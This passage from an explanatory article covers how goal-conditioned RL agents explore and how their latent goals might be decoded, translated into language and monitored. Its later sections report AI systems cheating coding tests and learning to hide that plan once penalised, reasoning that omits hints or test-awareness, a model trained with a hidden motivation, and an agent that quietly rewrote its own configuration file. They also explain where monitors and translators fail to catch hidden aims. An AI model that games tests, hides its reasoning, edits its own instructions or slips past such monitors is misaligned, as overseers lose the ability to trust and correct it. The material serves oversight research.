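$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s, a) \cdot \psi(g) + \tau H(\pi(\cdot \mid s, g))\right]$$

The term $H$ is larger when the policy varies its actions more, and $\tau$ sets how much that matters.

Researchers usually give such an agent practice goals of varying difficulty. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave it only the final, difficult goal. In three of their four tasks, a simulated robot arm had to put a block in a bin, a lid on a box or a peg in a hole. In the fourth, a point had to get through a spiral maze. Random actions solved none of the tasks in at least 400,000 episodes. The agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 to 15,895 episodes, depending on the task. Before that, the arm learned to reach, push and grasp, but it also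 flipped the lid over and pushed the block far away in a random direction.

This was puzzling because, until the agent first reaches the goal, its recordings contain no examples of actions that lead there. Liu and colleagues expected the critic (the part that computes the product) to give meaningless values for the goal. They had no clear theoretical explanation for why the method explored so well.

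### An implicit reward for resemblance

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. They assume that training brings the vector for an action into line with the average vector of the states that follow it:

$$\phi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\psi(s_f)\right]$$

Substituting this into the policy's objective turns the product with the goal into a discounted sum over the states the agent will pass through. Each state contributes

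$$r(s) = \psi(s) \cdot \psi(g)$$

The agent therefore acts as though it were rewarded for being in states whose vectors resemble the goal's. This implicit reward has the same role as Director's goal reward, except that nobody wrote it into the agent. Bastankhah and colleagues prove the assumption only for idealised cases, such as episodes that share no states, so the argument for the implicit reward also depends on their experiments.

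Suppose the agent can turn left into an alcove it has never visited, where the similarity to the goal is 0.8, or right across a familiar floor, where the similarity is 0.1. The goal lies to the right and has a similarity of 1 to itself. In past runs to the right, the agent mostly wandered, so the critic predicts that it will spend only a tenth of its discounted future at the goal. Turning right then scores $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19$, while turning left scores 0.8, so the agent goes left.

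The agent stops heading for the alcove after exploring it. At the start of training, all states have similar vectors, so they all resemble the goal. A component that every vector shares doesn't help distinguish one moment from another, and because Bastankhah and colleagues scale all vectors to length 1, it leaves less of each vector for components that do. Training therefore removes it from the states the agent visits. Under simplified conditions, they prove that the similarity between the goal and explored states without it falls to 0. Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal appears among the later states in the recordings, and training raises its similarity to the states that led to it.

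The researchers first checked this in a version of the agent without neural networks, which stores a vector for each state in a table and knows the result of every action. The agent had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. Before it first solved the puzzle, the states it visited most came to resemble the goal least. Afterwards, the relationship reversed. The agent needed about 100 times as much experience when the researchers replaced the vectors with a table of separate similarity scores. These results show that the exploration depends on the vectors but doesn't require a neural network.

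The researchers also ran the table-based agent in a maze of four connected rooms with an imaginary goal, a random vector that matched no state. The rooms it visited first were the first to lose their similarity to the goal, and the last room it reached was the last to lose it. Eventually the similarity was 0 everywhere and the agent wandered at random. In a separate test with neural networks, the researchers made the agent always travel in one direction, and similarity fell along the paths it used.

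### Moving the agent and changing the rooms

These results show how similarity changes, but not whether it controls where the agent goes. To test this, Bastankhah and colleagues intervened in three ways on the neural-network version of the agent in point mazes.

In one experiment, researchers paused training at various points and moved the agent's starting position closer to the goal. The agent went to the nearest region with high similarity to the goal, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. An observer who knew only the goal state would have predicted the shorter path.

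In another experiment, the researchers took the states in a patch of floor in the top-right room of the four-room maze and set their vectors to $\psi(g)$, the goal's vector. The agent visited that room much more than in a control run without the change. Even when it reached the real goal, it often detoured through the patch. The goal state and its vector had not changed, so reading the goal vector more accurately could not have revealed the detour, which was caused by how the agent encoded a different part of the maze.

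The third intervention set the vectors of all the states in one room to $-\psi(g)$, which gives them a similarity of $-1$ to the goal, the lowest possible value. The agent systematically avoided the room and found another way to the goal, whether the researchers made the change during or after training. This held for two different rooms. The intervention left the goal unchanged and altered the agent's representations of places on the way, unlike the steering of the sequence models described earlier, which changed the vector that carried the subgoal.

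All three results are in the direction the implicit reward predicts, and together they are good evidence for it in these mazes. However, the paper describes them mostly qualitatively and doesn't report how often the agent chose the lookalike over the goal. The agent might also be drawn to anything out of place, and a stricter control would have tested this by giving the patch an equally unusual vector that didn't resemble the goal. An experiment with the table-based agent partly addresses this possibility. Two small patches started with a similarity of 0 in a maze where everything else resembled an imaginary goal, and the agent stayed away from them.

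Bastankhah and colleagues present avoiding the room as a preliminary step towards safer exploration. The method penalises time in the room but does not block entry. Suppose the only route to the goal takes 20 steps through the room, and the agent can then stay at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the crossing subtracts about 18.2 from the discounted return and the time at the goal adds about 81.8, so the implicit reward favours crossing. In their tests, another route was always open. The engineer also has to know which states are in the room. This is easy with coordinates in a simulated maze, but a robot with a camera would first need a way to recognise the room.

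### Drawing a similarity map

Bastankhah and colleagues plot the similarity of each state to the goal as a heat map. For a maze, the procedure has four steps:

1. Encode the goal to get $\psi(g)$.
2. Divide the floor into a grid and encode the state at the centre of each cell.
3. Multiply each cell's vector by the goal's, number by number, and add up the results.
4. Colour each cell by the total.

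The agent should head for a nearby area with a high total, because later rewards count for less and the highest peak on the map may be too far away to matter. The totals aren't probabilities of reaching the goal. With vectors of length 1, they lie between −1 and 1, and early in training they are high for states unrelated to the goal.

The map can also show goals that don't correspond to a single state. Using the table-based agent, the researchers added the vectors of two goal states and rescaled the result to length 1. The agent visited both states, and in many episodes it alternated between them. The map was bright around each state, whereas a decoder would have had to draw the combined vector as one picture.

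A map has to be redrawn as training proceeds, because exploration changes it. On the project page, Bastankhah and colleagues animate the map for the Tower of Hanoi beside a count of recent visits, so the two can be compared at each stage. The map also depends on the network. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) includes maps for a simulated ant that has to start by moving away from its goal to get around a wall. These maps show the critic's estimate of how well the ant will do at reaching the goal from each position, not the similarity between two states. A critic with four layers gave high values near the start, where the ant was close to the goal in a straight line but on the wrong side of the wall. With 64 layers, the values were highest at the goal and tapered off along the corridor. Someone reading the two maps would expect different behaviour, even though the goal was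 the same.

Each cell of a similarity map requires one pass through the encoder and, with the 64-number vectors that Bastankhah and colleagues used, 64 multiplications. The difficulty is that the number of cells grows quickly as coordinates are added. In another set of experiments, they divided an 11-by-11 maze into 121 cells to measure how much of it the agent explored. Adding a third coordinate in one room raised the number to 371, and adding it everywhere raised it to 1,331. A similarity map at that resolution would need the same number of cells. With six coordinates, it would need about 1.8 million. A robot arm with a movable object can easily have ten coordinates, which would require about 26 billion cells.

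For the arm that puts a block in a bin, the researchers therefore drew a flat cross-section showing similarity at different horizontal positions of the gripper. Early in training, the gripper moved towards areas of high similarity, and the similarity in those areas then faded as the gripper moved on to others. This matches the pattern in the mazes, although the researchers only observed the arm and didn't intervene. A cross-section also holds every other variable fixed, so if similarity were high only when the gripper was closed, a cross-section drawn with the gripper open would miss it.

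Agents that learn from camera images pose a harder problem because nobody can lay out a grid of all possible images. An engineer could instead score the frames in the replay buffer, which holds a million steps in these experiments, few enough to encode. But before the agent finds its goal, it is most attracted to places it hasn't visited, and the buffer contains no frames of those. An image generator could supply some, but it might also produce states that cannot occur, as RIG's image model did.

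### Early training, small mazes and borrowed goals

All the interventions took place in small two-dimensional mazes, where the agent's state is essentially its position. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) applies contrastive learning with a single fixed goal to a wider range of tasks, including some with several agents. It is an open question whether agents in those tasks also head for whatever resembles their goal.

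The detours may also fade during training. A lookalike region loses its similarity to the goal when the agent explores it without finding the goal, and Liu and colleagues found that exploration slowed once their agent reached the goal reliably. The patch in the four-room maze could not lose its similarity this way because the researchers held its vectors fixed. If the detours do fade, the goal state may be a good guide to where a fully trained agent will go from its usual starting place. A map would be more useful early in training, or when the agent starts somewhere unfamiliar. Researchers could measure the difference by starting the agent from many places at each stage of training and recording how often it goes first to the region the map predicts and how often it goes straight to the goal.

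In all the main experiments, a person chose one goal and the agent kept it throughout training. An agent that sets its own goals changes them, which could alter the mechanism. In the maze with the two dissimilar patches, Bastankhah and colleagues also tried drawing a new random goal vector for every episode. The agent no longer avoided the patches, and the similarity of explored states to the original imaginary goal didn't fall to 0. When the agent then pursued that goal, it often got stuck in small areas where the similarity had stayed slightly higher. Because the new goals were random, the result shows what changing goals can do, but not what happens when an agent selects goals for a reason.

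*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) introduces an agent that would suit a proper test. It learns by contrastive reinforcement learning and proposes its own goals during training. Researchers could save these goals, draw a map for each, and repeat the three interventions: move the agent, make a patch resemble the current goal, and give a room the opposite vector. They would have to change the patch and the room whenever the goal changed, because a room whose vector is opposite to one goal might look attractive under the next. They should also include proposed goals that match no reachable state. The imaginary goal suggests that the maps for these would start bright and gradually go dark as the agent explores, but only if the agent keeps the goal long enough.

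The same agent has a module that infers a demonstrator's goal from a demonstration. If this module were applied to the agent's own behaviour while the agent was heading for a lookalike, it could well identify the lookalike as the goal. Comparing the module's output with the saved goal and the map would show when that happens.

Researchers would also have to check how each agent uses similarity. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), the agent is given no goal, and its reward is the negative of the contrastive similarity between its current situation and the states that follow. It therefore seeks out situations where it is hard to predict what comes next. On a map of that similarity, the agent would have the least reason to visit the areas with the highest values.

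## Putting latent goals into words

A person has to look at a picture or a similarity map to learn anything from it, but software can search thousands of sentences such as "go to the blue wall" and compare them with a list of things the agent must not do. Designers can build an agent that sets its goals in language, or they can train another network to translate the agent's latent vectors into sentences. In the terms of *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a readable policy gives intrinsic explanations, and a translation produced after training is a post-hoc explanation.

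### Agents that choose their goals in sentences

IMAGINE, an agent that Cédric Colas and colleagues presented in 2020, explores a simulated room with animals, plants and furniture. A simulated partner describes what the agent has just achieved, and the agent uses these descriptions to learn a reward function that determines whether a sentence is true of the current scene. It then invents goals by recombining words from sentences it has heard. Although the partner described animals growing but never plants, IMAGINE set itself goals about growing plants. At first it brought them food as well as water, because either makes animals grow, but it later learned to bring only water.

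Anyone can read "grow a red plant", but the agent's learned reward function determines which scenes count as success, and it can misjudge them. Some of IMAGINE's recombined sentences also described things that could not happen in the room. Voyager, an agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, used the language model GPT-4 to propose its own tasks in Minecraft, write code to carry them out and check the results. It too sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which the game doesn't have. Its checks also sometimes failed. For example, they didn't count a spider's string as evidence that the agent had killed the spider.

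Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026), in *Skill-Latent Rewards*, used language for the subgoals of a hierarchical agent. In one grid-world task, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. A language model wrote several possible lists of subgoals, and the researchers trained an agent with each list and kept the one that earned the highest average reward. During the task, a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, picks the sentence that best matches the current image:

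$$\hat{g}_t = \arg\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} f(s_t, g)$$

Here $s_t$ is the image, $\mathcal{G}$ is the list and $f$ scores how well a sentence fits. The agent then receives the chosen sentence as its subgoal.

A list of three subgoals (pick up the key, open the door, reach the goal) worked better than a list of five that also included walking to the key and to the door. The list was chosen for reward, so the agent got the less detailed description of its route. Its log of subgoals would also look orderly even if the policy were failing. If the agent had the key and was walking in circles, the vision-language model would still have to pick one of the three sentences, probably "open the door". As with the prompts in LGSD, the words influence what earns reward but don't guarantee the behaviour.

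### A sentence or a vector between two parts of a robot

In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, a model that controls mobile robots in unfamiliar homes. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", the model first writes the next subtask, perhaps "pick up the pillow", and then generates about a second of movement. According to the company's paper, the step that generates movement receives the subtask and the robot's observations, but not the original instruction. People had labelled the training recordings with such subtasks.

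Figure, which builds humanoid robots, chose a vector to connect the two networks in its Helix system. According to Figure, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters processes camera images and the user's instruction seven to nine times a second, and condenses what matters for the task into a single latent vector. A much smaller network uses this vector and its own camera images to control the robot's upper body 200 times a second. Figure trains the two networks together, so errors in the robot's movements directly change what the larger network learns to put into the vector.

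With a vector, the designers don't need to label subtasks or decide in advance which distinctions matter. The slow network can pass on a grip angle or a degree of urgency that would be awkward to phrase, and it doesn't have to write a sentence one token at a time. But a monitor can't check the subtask before the robot acts on it. With π0.5, a simple filter could stop the robot when the subtask mentions a knife. With Helix, the filter could check the user's instruction but not the slow network's interpretation of it. The meanings of the vector's numbers may also change whenever Figure retrains the networks, because nothing keeps them fixed.

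But a sentence leaves a lot open. "Pick up the pillow" doesn't specify how hard to grip it or what the arm may knock over on the way, so π0.5 has to determine those details when it generates movements. An engineer could test how much the sentence controls by replacing it with "pick up the book" while keeping the images the same. In Helix, the equivalent test would be to insert a vector recorded during another task.

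*LatentRAG* (2026) describes a language model that answers questions by searching for documents, using latent vectors in place of written thoughts and search queries. The model is also trained to reconstruct the corresponding sentences from those vectors, so an overseer can read them when needed. Using vectors made the system substantially more efficient with little or no loss in performance. But if the search uses the vector, a plausible decoded query might leave out something that affects the results. The overseer could check this by running the decoded query as an ordinary search and comparing the documents it finds with those the vector found.

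### Describing what a robot is about to do

An agent like Director can already decode its goals into images, so the simplest translator is an image-captioning model. *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with translating the latent vectors directly. Its system, FOREWARN, helps a robot arm choose between candidate movements. A DreamerV3 world model predicts the latent vectors that would follow from each movement, and a vision-language model describes the outcome in words, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".

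The researchers collected 350 recordings per task, used 300 for training, and wrote the descriptions by hand. They then trained a small layer to convert the world model's vectors into inputs for the vision-language model, and adjusted that model at the same time while keeping the world model fixed. They scored each generated description by comparing it with the true one. The table gives the percentage of correct descriptions for picking up a cup and a bag of crisps.

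| Input to the language model | Trained on the descriptions? | Cup | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images decoded from the predicted vectors | No | 36 | 33 | 35 |
| Camera images of the real outcome | No | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| Current image and planned movements | Yes | 37 | 36 | 37 |
| Predicted vectors | Yes | 87 | 75 | 82 |
| Vectors encoded from the real outcome | Yes | 92 | 77 | 85 |

FOREWARN was wrong about 18% of the time. It was still wrong 15% of the time when given vectors from the real outcome, so the translation accounts for more of the mistakes than the world model's predictions do. GPT-4o, which captioned images instead, was wrong 65% of the time with decoded images and 48% with real ones. FOREWARN was trained on the descriptions and GPT-4o was not, so this gap does not show that vectors are easier to put into words than pictures. A fairer comparison would train a captioner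 on decoded images with the same labels.

The descriptions helped when the instructions changed. Under the original instruction to serve a guest a cup of water, FOREWARN and a simple classifier that predicted success from the latent vectors both succeeded in 80% of trials. Wu and colleagues then added that the cup's handle was covered in oil, so the robot had to grasp the rim. FOREWARN still succeeded in 80% of trials, but the classifier failed in all of them. The classifier had learned which outcomes suited the old instruction. FOREWARN's descriptions stated only where the robot would grasp the cup, so the language model could judge them by a rule introduced after training. An overseer who thinks of a new prohibition would benefit in the same way. There were few trials, and the margins of error were around 13 percentage points.

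FOREWARN translates predictions rather than goals. A similar translator could take Director's goals as input, but someone would have to check that it also works on goals, as with a probe trained on observed states. Zhang and colleagues plan to align H-JEPA's latent vectors with language.

### Asking questions about a network's internal vectors

Researchers have gone further with language models, whose internal vectors (activations) are in some ways easier to translate because the models already work with words. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained one language model, the translator, to answer questions about the activations of another, the target. Each training example starts with a prompt that gives the target a goal or a persona, such as talking like a pirate. The translator receives the resulting activations and a question about them, and learns to answer correctly.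 Another language model wrote the prompts, questions and answers. The training set had 16,732 items, of which 4,670 concerned goals.

When the target model had 8 billion parameters, the translator correctly picked the model's hidden persona from a list of 25 in 92% to 100% of cases. On six tests of factual knowledge, its accuracy ranged from 39% to 90%. These figures are less reassuring than they look because the persona was in the prompt. A translator could recover the prompt from the activations and answer from that text, which researchers call text inversion.

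Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested similar translators on information that never appeared in the prompt. They trained on about a million examples, including the *LatentQA* data, yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task in which the translator predicts the words before or after a passage from the passage's activations. They then applied the translators to models with secrets from later training:

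- One set of models gave clues to a secret word without ever using it. The translator named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations.
- Another model followed hidden instructions, and the translator identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%.
- Other models had learned facts about fictional people, such as a favourite food, and the prompt gave only a name. The translators were right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

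The translators can therefore do more than reconstruct the prompt, but they are often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues note that the translators were not trained to express uncertainty and frequently answer even when their confidence is low.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found a partial remedy. They asked for the secret word ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight responses agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the method gave an answer for only 19.4% of the items. Agreement shows only that the translator is consistent, so the method would miss a mistake that the translator makes every time.

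Mistakes can also come from how the translator responds to a question. On one test for flattery, the original translator was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "no" to everything. But if an overseer picked one flattering case and one ordinary case at random, the translator would give "yes" a higher probability for the flattering case 83% of the time. Bauer and colleagues also concluded that many questions in the *LatentQA* data ask for details that the activations may not contain, which encourages the translator to guess.

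It is hard to give a general error rate for such methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists doubts about whether *LatentQA*'s translator generalizes to new cases. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce *LatentQA* from the released code and trained model, but draws no conclusion from this about whether the method works.

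### What human labels can teach a translator

Even a translator that passes every available test could be wrong in the cases that matter most. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explain why in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond, and people check on the diamond through a camera. If a thief placed a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, people would think the diamond was safe, even though the AI's internal vectors might encode that it was gone. The problem is how to train a translator that would report the theft.

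The same problem can arise with the maze robot. Its manager sets the blue wall as a goal, and the robot touches the ball on the way. People who watch the recordings see the robot go to the ball every time, so they label the goal vector "go to the ball". The argument then runs as follows:

1. The vector contains something that people can't tell from the evidence they have. In this case, the goal is the wall.
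2. People supply the answers for the translator's training, and they base them on that evidence.
3. Where people are right, two kinds of translator fit their answers equally well. A direct translator reports what the vector contains, while a human simulator predicts what a person would say about it.
4. Where people are wrong, only the human simulator fits their answers.
5. Training selects a translator that fits the answers and is easy to learn.

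Training may therefore produce the human simulator, and no test scored against the same people's answers would reveal it. If someone moved the ball, this translator might still describe the goal as "go to the ball" while the robot drove to the wall.

One reply is to get the answers from a source other than human judgement, which removes the second premise. A simulator records the robot's true position, and the researchers who trained the models with secret words knew each word. But this works only for facts that someone can record or plant. For a goal the agent has invented, the translator would have to generalise from cases with known answers, and the 14% result for facts about fictional people shows that it can generalise poorly.

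Another reply is that the direct translator may be easier to learn, because the information is already in the vector, whereas simulating a person requires a model of what people notice and how they reason. This is plausible for a small robot whose vectors mostly encode positions. Christiano and colleagues doubt that it is always true. A powerful AI may already have a good model of people, and its concepts may be hard to translate into human ones. They considered several ways of favouring the direct translator, such as penalising complicated translators, and for each one they described a situation in which it would fail. But they were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so their counterexamples do not show how often the problem would occur in practice.

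In related work, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) trained models to give clues to a secret word, then trained translators on those models' activations. A translator trained on the model that hides "moon" was worse at finding "moon" than translators trained on other models, the opposite of what one would expect. On the most heavily trained clue-giving models, a translator trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for translators trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same word.

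A probe could still find the word inside the translator, even though the translator's answer left it out. The translator may have omitted the word because it was present in every training example and so never helped tell one answer from another. This shows that a translator can learn to leave out something it could have reported, though it doesn't test Christiano's argument, because the translator was not imitating people's mistakes. If an overseer trained a translator on an agent that always had the same hidden aim, the translator might become worse at reporting that aim. Bersia and Gaintseva found smaller differences for models trained to refuse questions about the word.

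### Translating there and back

A translator can also learn without anyone labelling the contents of a vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two networks together. One turns an activation $h$ into a written explanation, and the other tries to recover the activation from the explanation alone. Training minimises

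$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $z$ is the explanation and $R(z)$ is the recovered activation. The loss contains no human judgement of whether an explanation is correct, so this method avoids the second premise more fully than planted secrets do.

The loss doesn't require readable text either, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code in which "rabbit" stood for something else. The researchers guarded against this by first training the networks on text summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and by penalising large departures from the original writing style. The method therefore starts from a guess that activations contain a summary of the text so far.

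An explanation can also score well on the loss while omitting small but important details. The trained networks recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations. If a vector's goal accounted for 1% of this variation, an explanation could omit the goal and still recover the other 99%. The leg angle in H-JEPA raised the same problem.

To check whether the explanations reflect what the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyme. The explanation suggested that the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, converted the original and edited versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This steering worked about half the time, and some of the successful lines were odd. The result is evidence that the explanation described something that affects the output,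 but it doesn't show that every statement in the explanation was true.

Some statements in the explanations were false. One explanation of the rhyme quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Readers can check quotations against the prompt, but claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading explanations for recurring themes and confirming them by other means.

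Anthropic also tested whether explanations help to find hidden aims. It trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a secret motivation that caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and gave it to an automated auditor. The auditor, which had no access to the training data that had caused the habits, found the motivation in 12–15% of attempts with the explanations and in fewer than 3% without them. The network writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, which takes so much computation that Anthropic considers the method impractical for reading every token of a long transcript.

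### When the agent writes its own explanation

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, so an overseer can read their plans without a translator. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings an overseer can get the same insights from this text as from a translator. The overseer still needs to know whether the written plan is the one that determines the action.

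A model's written reasoning often leaves out something important. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed a model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers could tell when the reasoning was incomplete because they could compare the model's answers with and without the hint.

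The explanations from activations suggest similar omissions. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the explanations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude was treating the situation as a test, although it never wrote this down. For real conversations, the figure was below 1%. Anthropic cannot directly confirm these readings, but one would expect this difference between tests and real use if the readings were at least partly right.

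Training can make the written reasoning less informative. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model they were training on coding tasks often wrote openly about its plans to cheat the tests. When they penalised it for writing such plans, it learned in many cases to cheat without mentioning the plans. Training an agent to write acceptable subgoals could likewise make its sentences harmless without changing its behaviour. Written reasoning may also become less informative from one model to the next, so a check that worked on an earlier model may not work on a later one.

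Sentences therefore need the same kind of test as vectors. An engineer can change the stated subgoal and see whether the action changes, as in the proposed test for π0.5. The engineer can also change something the text doesn't mention and see whether the action changes. If a robot has written "pick up the pillow" but no longer picks it up when someone removes the phone beside it, the phone was probably part of the goal.

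## Monitoring an agent that keeps setting itself latent goals

An engineer can test the reading of one goal by changing it and watching what the agent does. A working agent may set goals far too quickly for that. In Director's maze, the robot acts 50 times a second, and the manager sets a new goal every eight steps:

$$\frac{50 \text{ steps per second}}{8 \text{ steps per goal}} = 6.25 \text{ goals per second} = 375 \text{ goals per minute}$$

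An episode of 3,000 steps lasts one minute, and at that rate Director's robot would set 180,000 goals in an eight-hour shift. Hafner and colleagues suggest that a human or automated observer might monitor these goals, but a person could check only a sample. Someone who spent ten seconds on each decoded picture would see 2,880 goals in a shift, or 1.6% of them. Even ten seconds may be too short. In the coffee-making study by Singh and colleagues, people who saw the generated images took about three and a half minutes to diagnose each failure. Director's robot would set more than 1,300 goals in that time.

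A random sample can reveal frequent behaviour but will usually miss rare events. If 100 of the goals in a shift were harmful, the sample would include at least one of them about 80% of the time. If the viewer recognised only half of the harmful goals, the chance of catching one would fall to about 55%. The sample would almost certainly miss a harmful goal that occurred only once.

### What a monitor would record

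Software can examine every goal. For the maze robot, a log entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | 1,024 numbers | An engineer can read the goal again later with a better tool |
| Decoded form | A picture, with the label "purple wall" from an image classifier | Software can search the labels and compare them with a list of prohibited goals |
| Feasibility score | 0.9 probability of arriving within 200 steps | Shows whether the agent could reach the goal |
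| Outcome | Goal reward rose from 0.62 to 0.71, and the robot moved 12 cm | Shows whether the agent behaved as the reading predicts |

Storage would not be a problem. An uncompressed vector and picture together take up about 16 kilobytes, so a robot that ran all day would need about 9 gigabytes. The feasibility score would need more work, because the evaluator that Zhao and colleagues built for grid worlds could not distinguish a target 16 steps away from an impossible one, and a route through the maze can take hundreds of steps.

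The entries are most useful in combination. If the picture is clear and the feasibility score is high but the goal reward doesn't rise, either the score is wrong or the worker is failing to reach the goal. If the manager keeps choosing a goal with a feasibility score near zero, it may be choosing that goal because of what the worker does while trying to reach it.

The monitor would also have to produce very few false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one goal in a thousand, it would raise a false alarm every 160 seconds, which is less time than Singh's participants needed for one case. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking in layers. Monitors that use little compute screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable monitors that use more. A person would then see only the cases that the software could not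 settle.

### How well people identify an agent's goal

This arrangement works only if the person can tell what the agent is trying to do, which researchers rarely test. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents, only 16 of which included a user study.

Towers and colleagues trained four agents with different rewards to play Ms. Pacman, an Atari game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. One agent earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for surviving. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so it tried to die quickly. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions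 for each of four types of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

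People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, although they did little better with it than by guessing. With the highlighted images, they were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, but about 24% of those were correct, so an overseer can't rely on feeling sure. Even with the video, people recognised the agent that was trying to die only 45% of the time. They mostly mistook it for one that was hunting ghosts or trying to survive, which is worrying for an overseer because an unusual goal looked like an ordinary one.

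Other studies also found modest benefits. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 124 people understood an agent that played a simple strategy game. Their understanding improved significantly only when they saw both highlighted images and bars showing the expected rewards. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber and colleagues, 2023) showed people how a game image would have to change for the agent to act differently. Participants scored 50% of the maximum on questions about the agents' strategies, compared with 37% in an earlier study that used highlighted images. However, this understanding did not help them choose the right agent for a given task.

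None of these studies used latent goals. The goals in the Ms. Pacman study were reward functions that stayed the same throughout the game, and people chose from a list of four. An overseer of an agent that sets its own goals has no such list. Researchers could repeat the study with agents like Director, using the same four rewards and showing people the decoded subgoals. This would test whether people can infer an agent's overall aim from the subgoals it sets, which is harder than recognising what is in a picture.

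### One code, two meanings

A log of an agent's goals is useful only if its entries keep their meaning. Director keeps training its world model, goal autoencoder, manager and worker, with one update for every 16 steps, in which time the manager sets two goals. The goal code 3-1-7-2-2-8-5-4 might therefore produce a purple wall this week and a brown one next month. Even if the goal decoder still produced the same 1,024 numbers, they could represent a different view, because the world model's code had changed. A classifier trained on the old vectors could then mislabel every new goal with no sign of error.

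The best remedy is to freeze and version the reader along with the agent. Engineers would deploy a frozen copy of the agent while another copy kept training. Before replacing the deployed copy, they would train a reader for the new copy and test it on recordings with known content. Every log entry would include a version number, so that engineers could later read an old vector with the networks that produced it.

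A decoded picture makes this easier, because it has the same format in every version. Software that recognises purple walls in pictures doesn't need retraining when the code for a purple wall changes. The software still depends on the decoder, so engineers would have to test the two together.

A frozen working copy can't learn from what happens between updates. The freeze also has to cover everything that influences the agent's goals. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that OpenClaw, a software agent built on a language model, scheduled a nightly task that added instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the resulting change in behaviour only two weeks later. Freezing the neural network would not have prevented this, because the change was in a text file.

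### Unfamiliar goals

Exploration leads an agent to states where its reader is least reliable. Director's novelty bonus rewards the manager for reaching states that are rare in the agent's recordings, and a reader trained on the same recordings will have had few examples of them.

A test on old recordings could hide this weakness. Suppose a reader misreads 2% of familiar goals and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of the goals in the recordings are unfamiliar, its overall error on them is about 2.4%. If the agent then explores a new part of the building and 25% of its goals are unfamiliar, the error rises to 11.5%, although the reader hasn't changed.

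The monitor should therefore flag unfamiliar vectors instead of giving them the nearest label. It could measure unfamiliarity by the reconstruction error that Director uses for its exploration bonus, but it would need a copy of the goal autoencoder frozen when engineers trained the reader. The agent's own copy keeps learning, so a new corridor would soon count as familiar even though the reader was never trained on it. The monitor should also score the states the robot passes through, since a familiar goal can lead it through unfamiliar places.

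This check would miss anything the encoder leaves out, though a separate check on the raw camera frames could catch some of it.

The maze robot would also produce about 94 flags a minute if 25% of its goals were unfamiliar. Sheth and colleagues propose budgets that limit how much an agent's output can change from one step to the next. A similar budget could limit the number of unfamiliar goals per hour to what people can review, and the manager would have to choose familiar goals the rest of the time. This would slow the agent's exploration, so designers would have to decide how much exploration to give up.

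### Harmless steps to a harmful result

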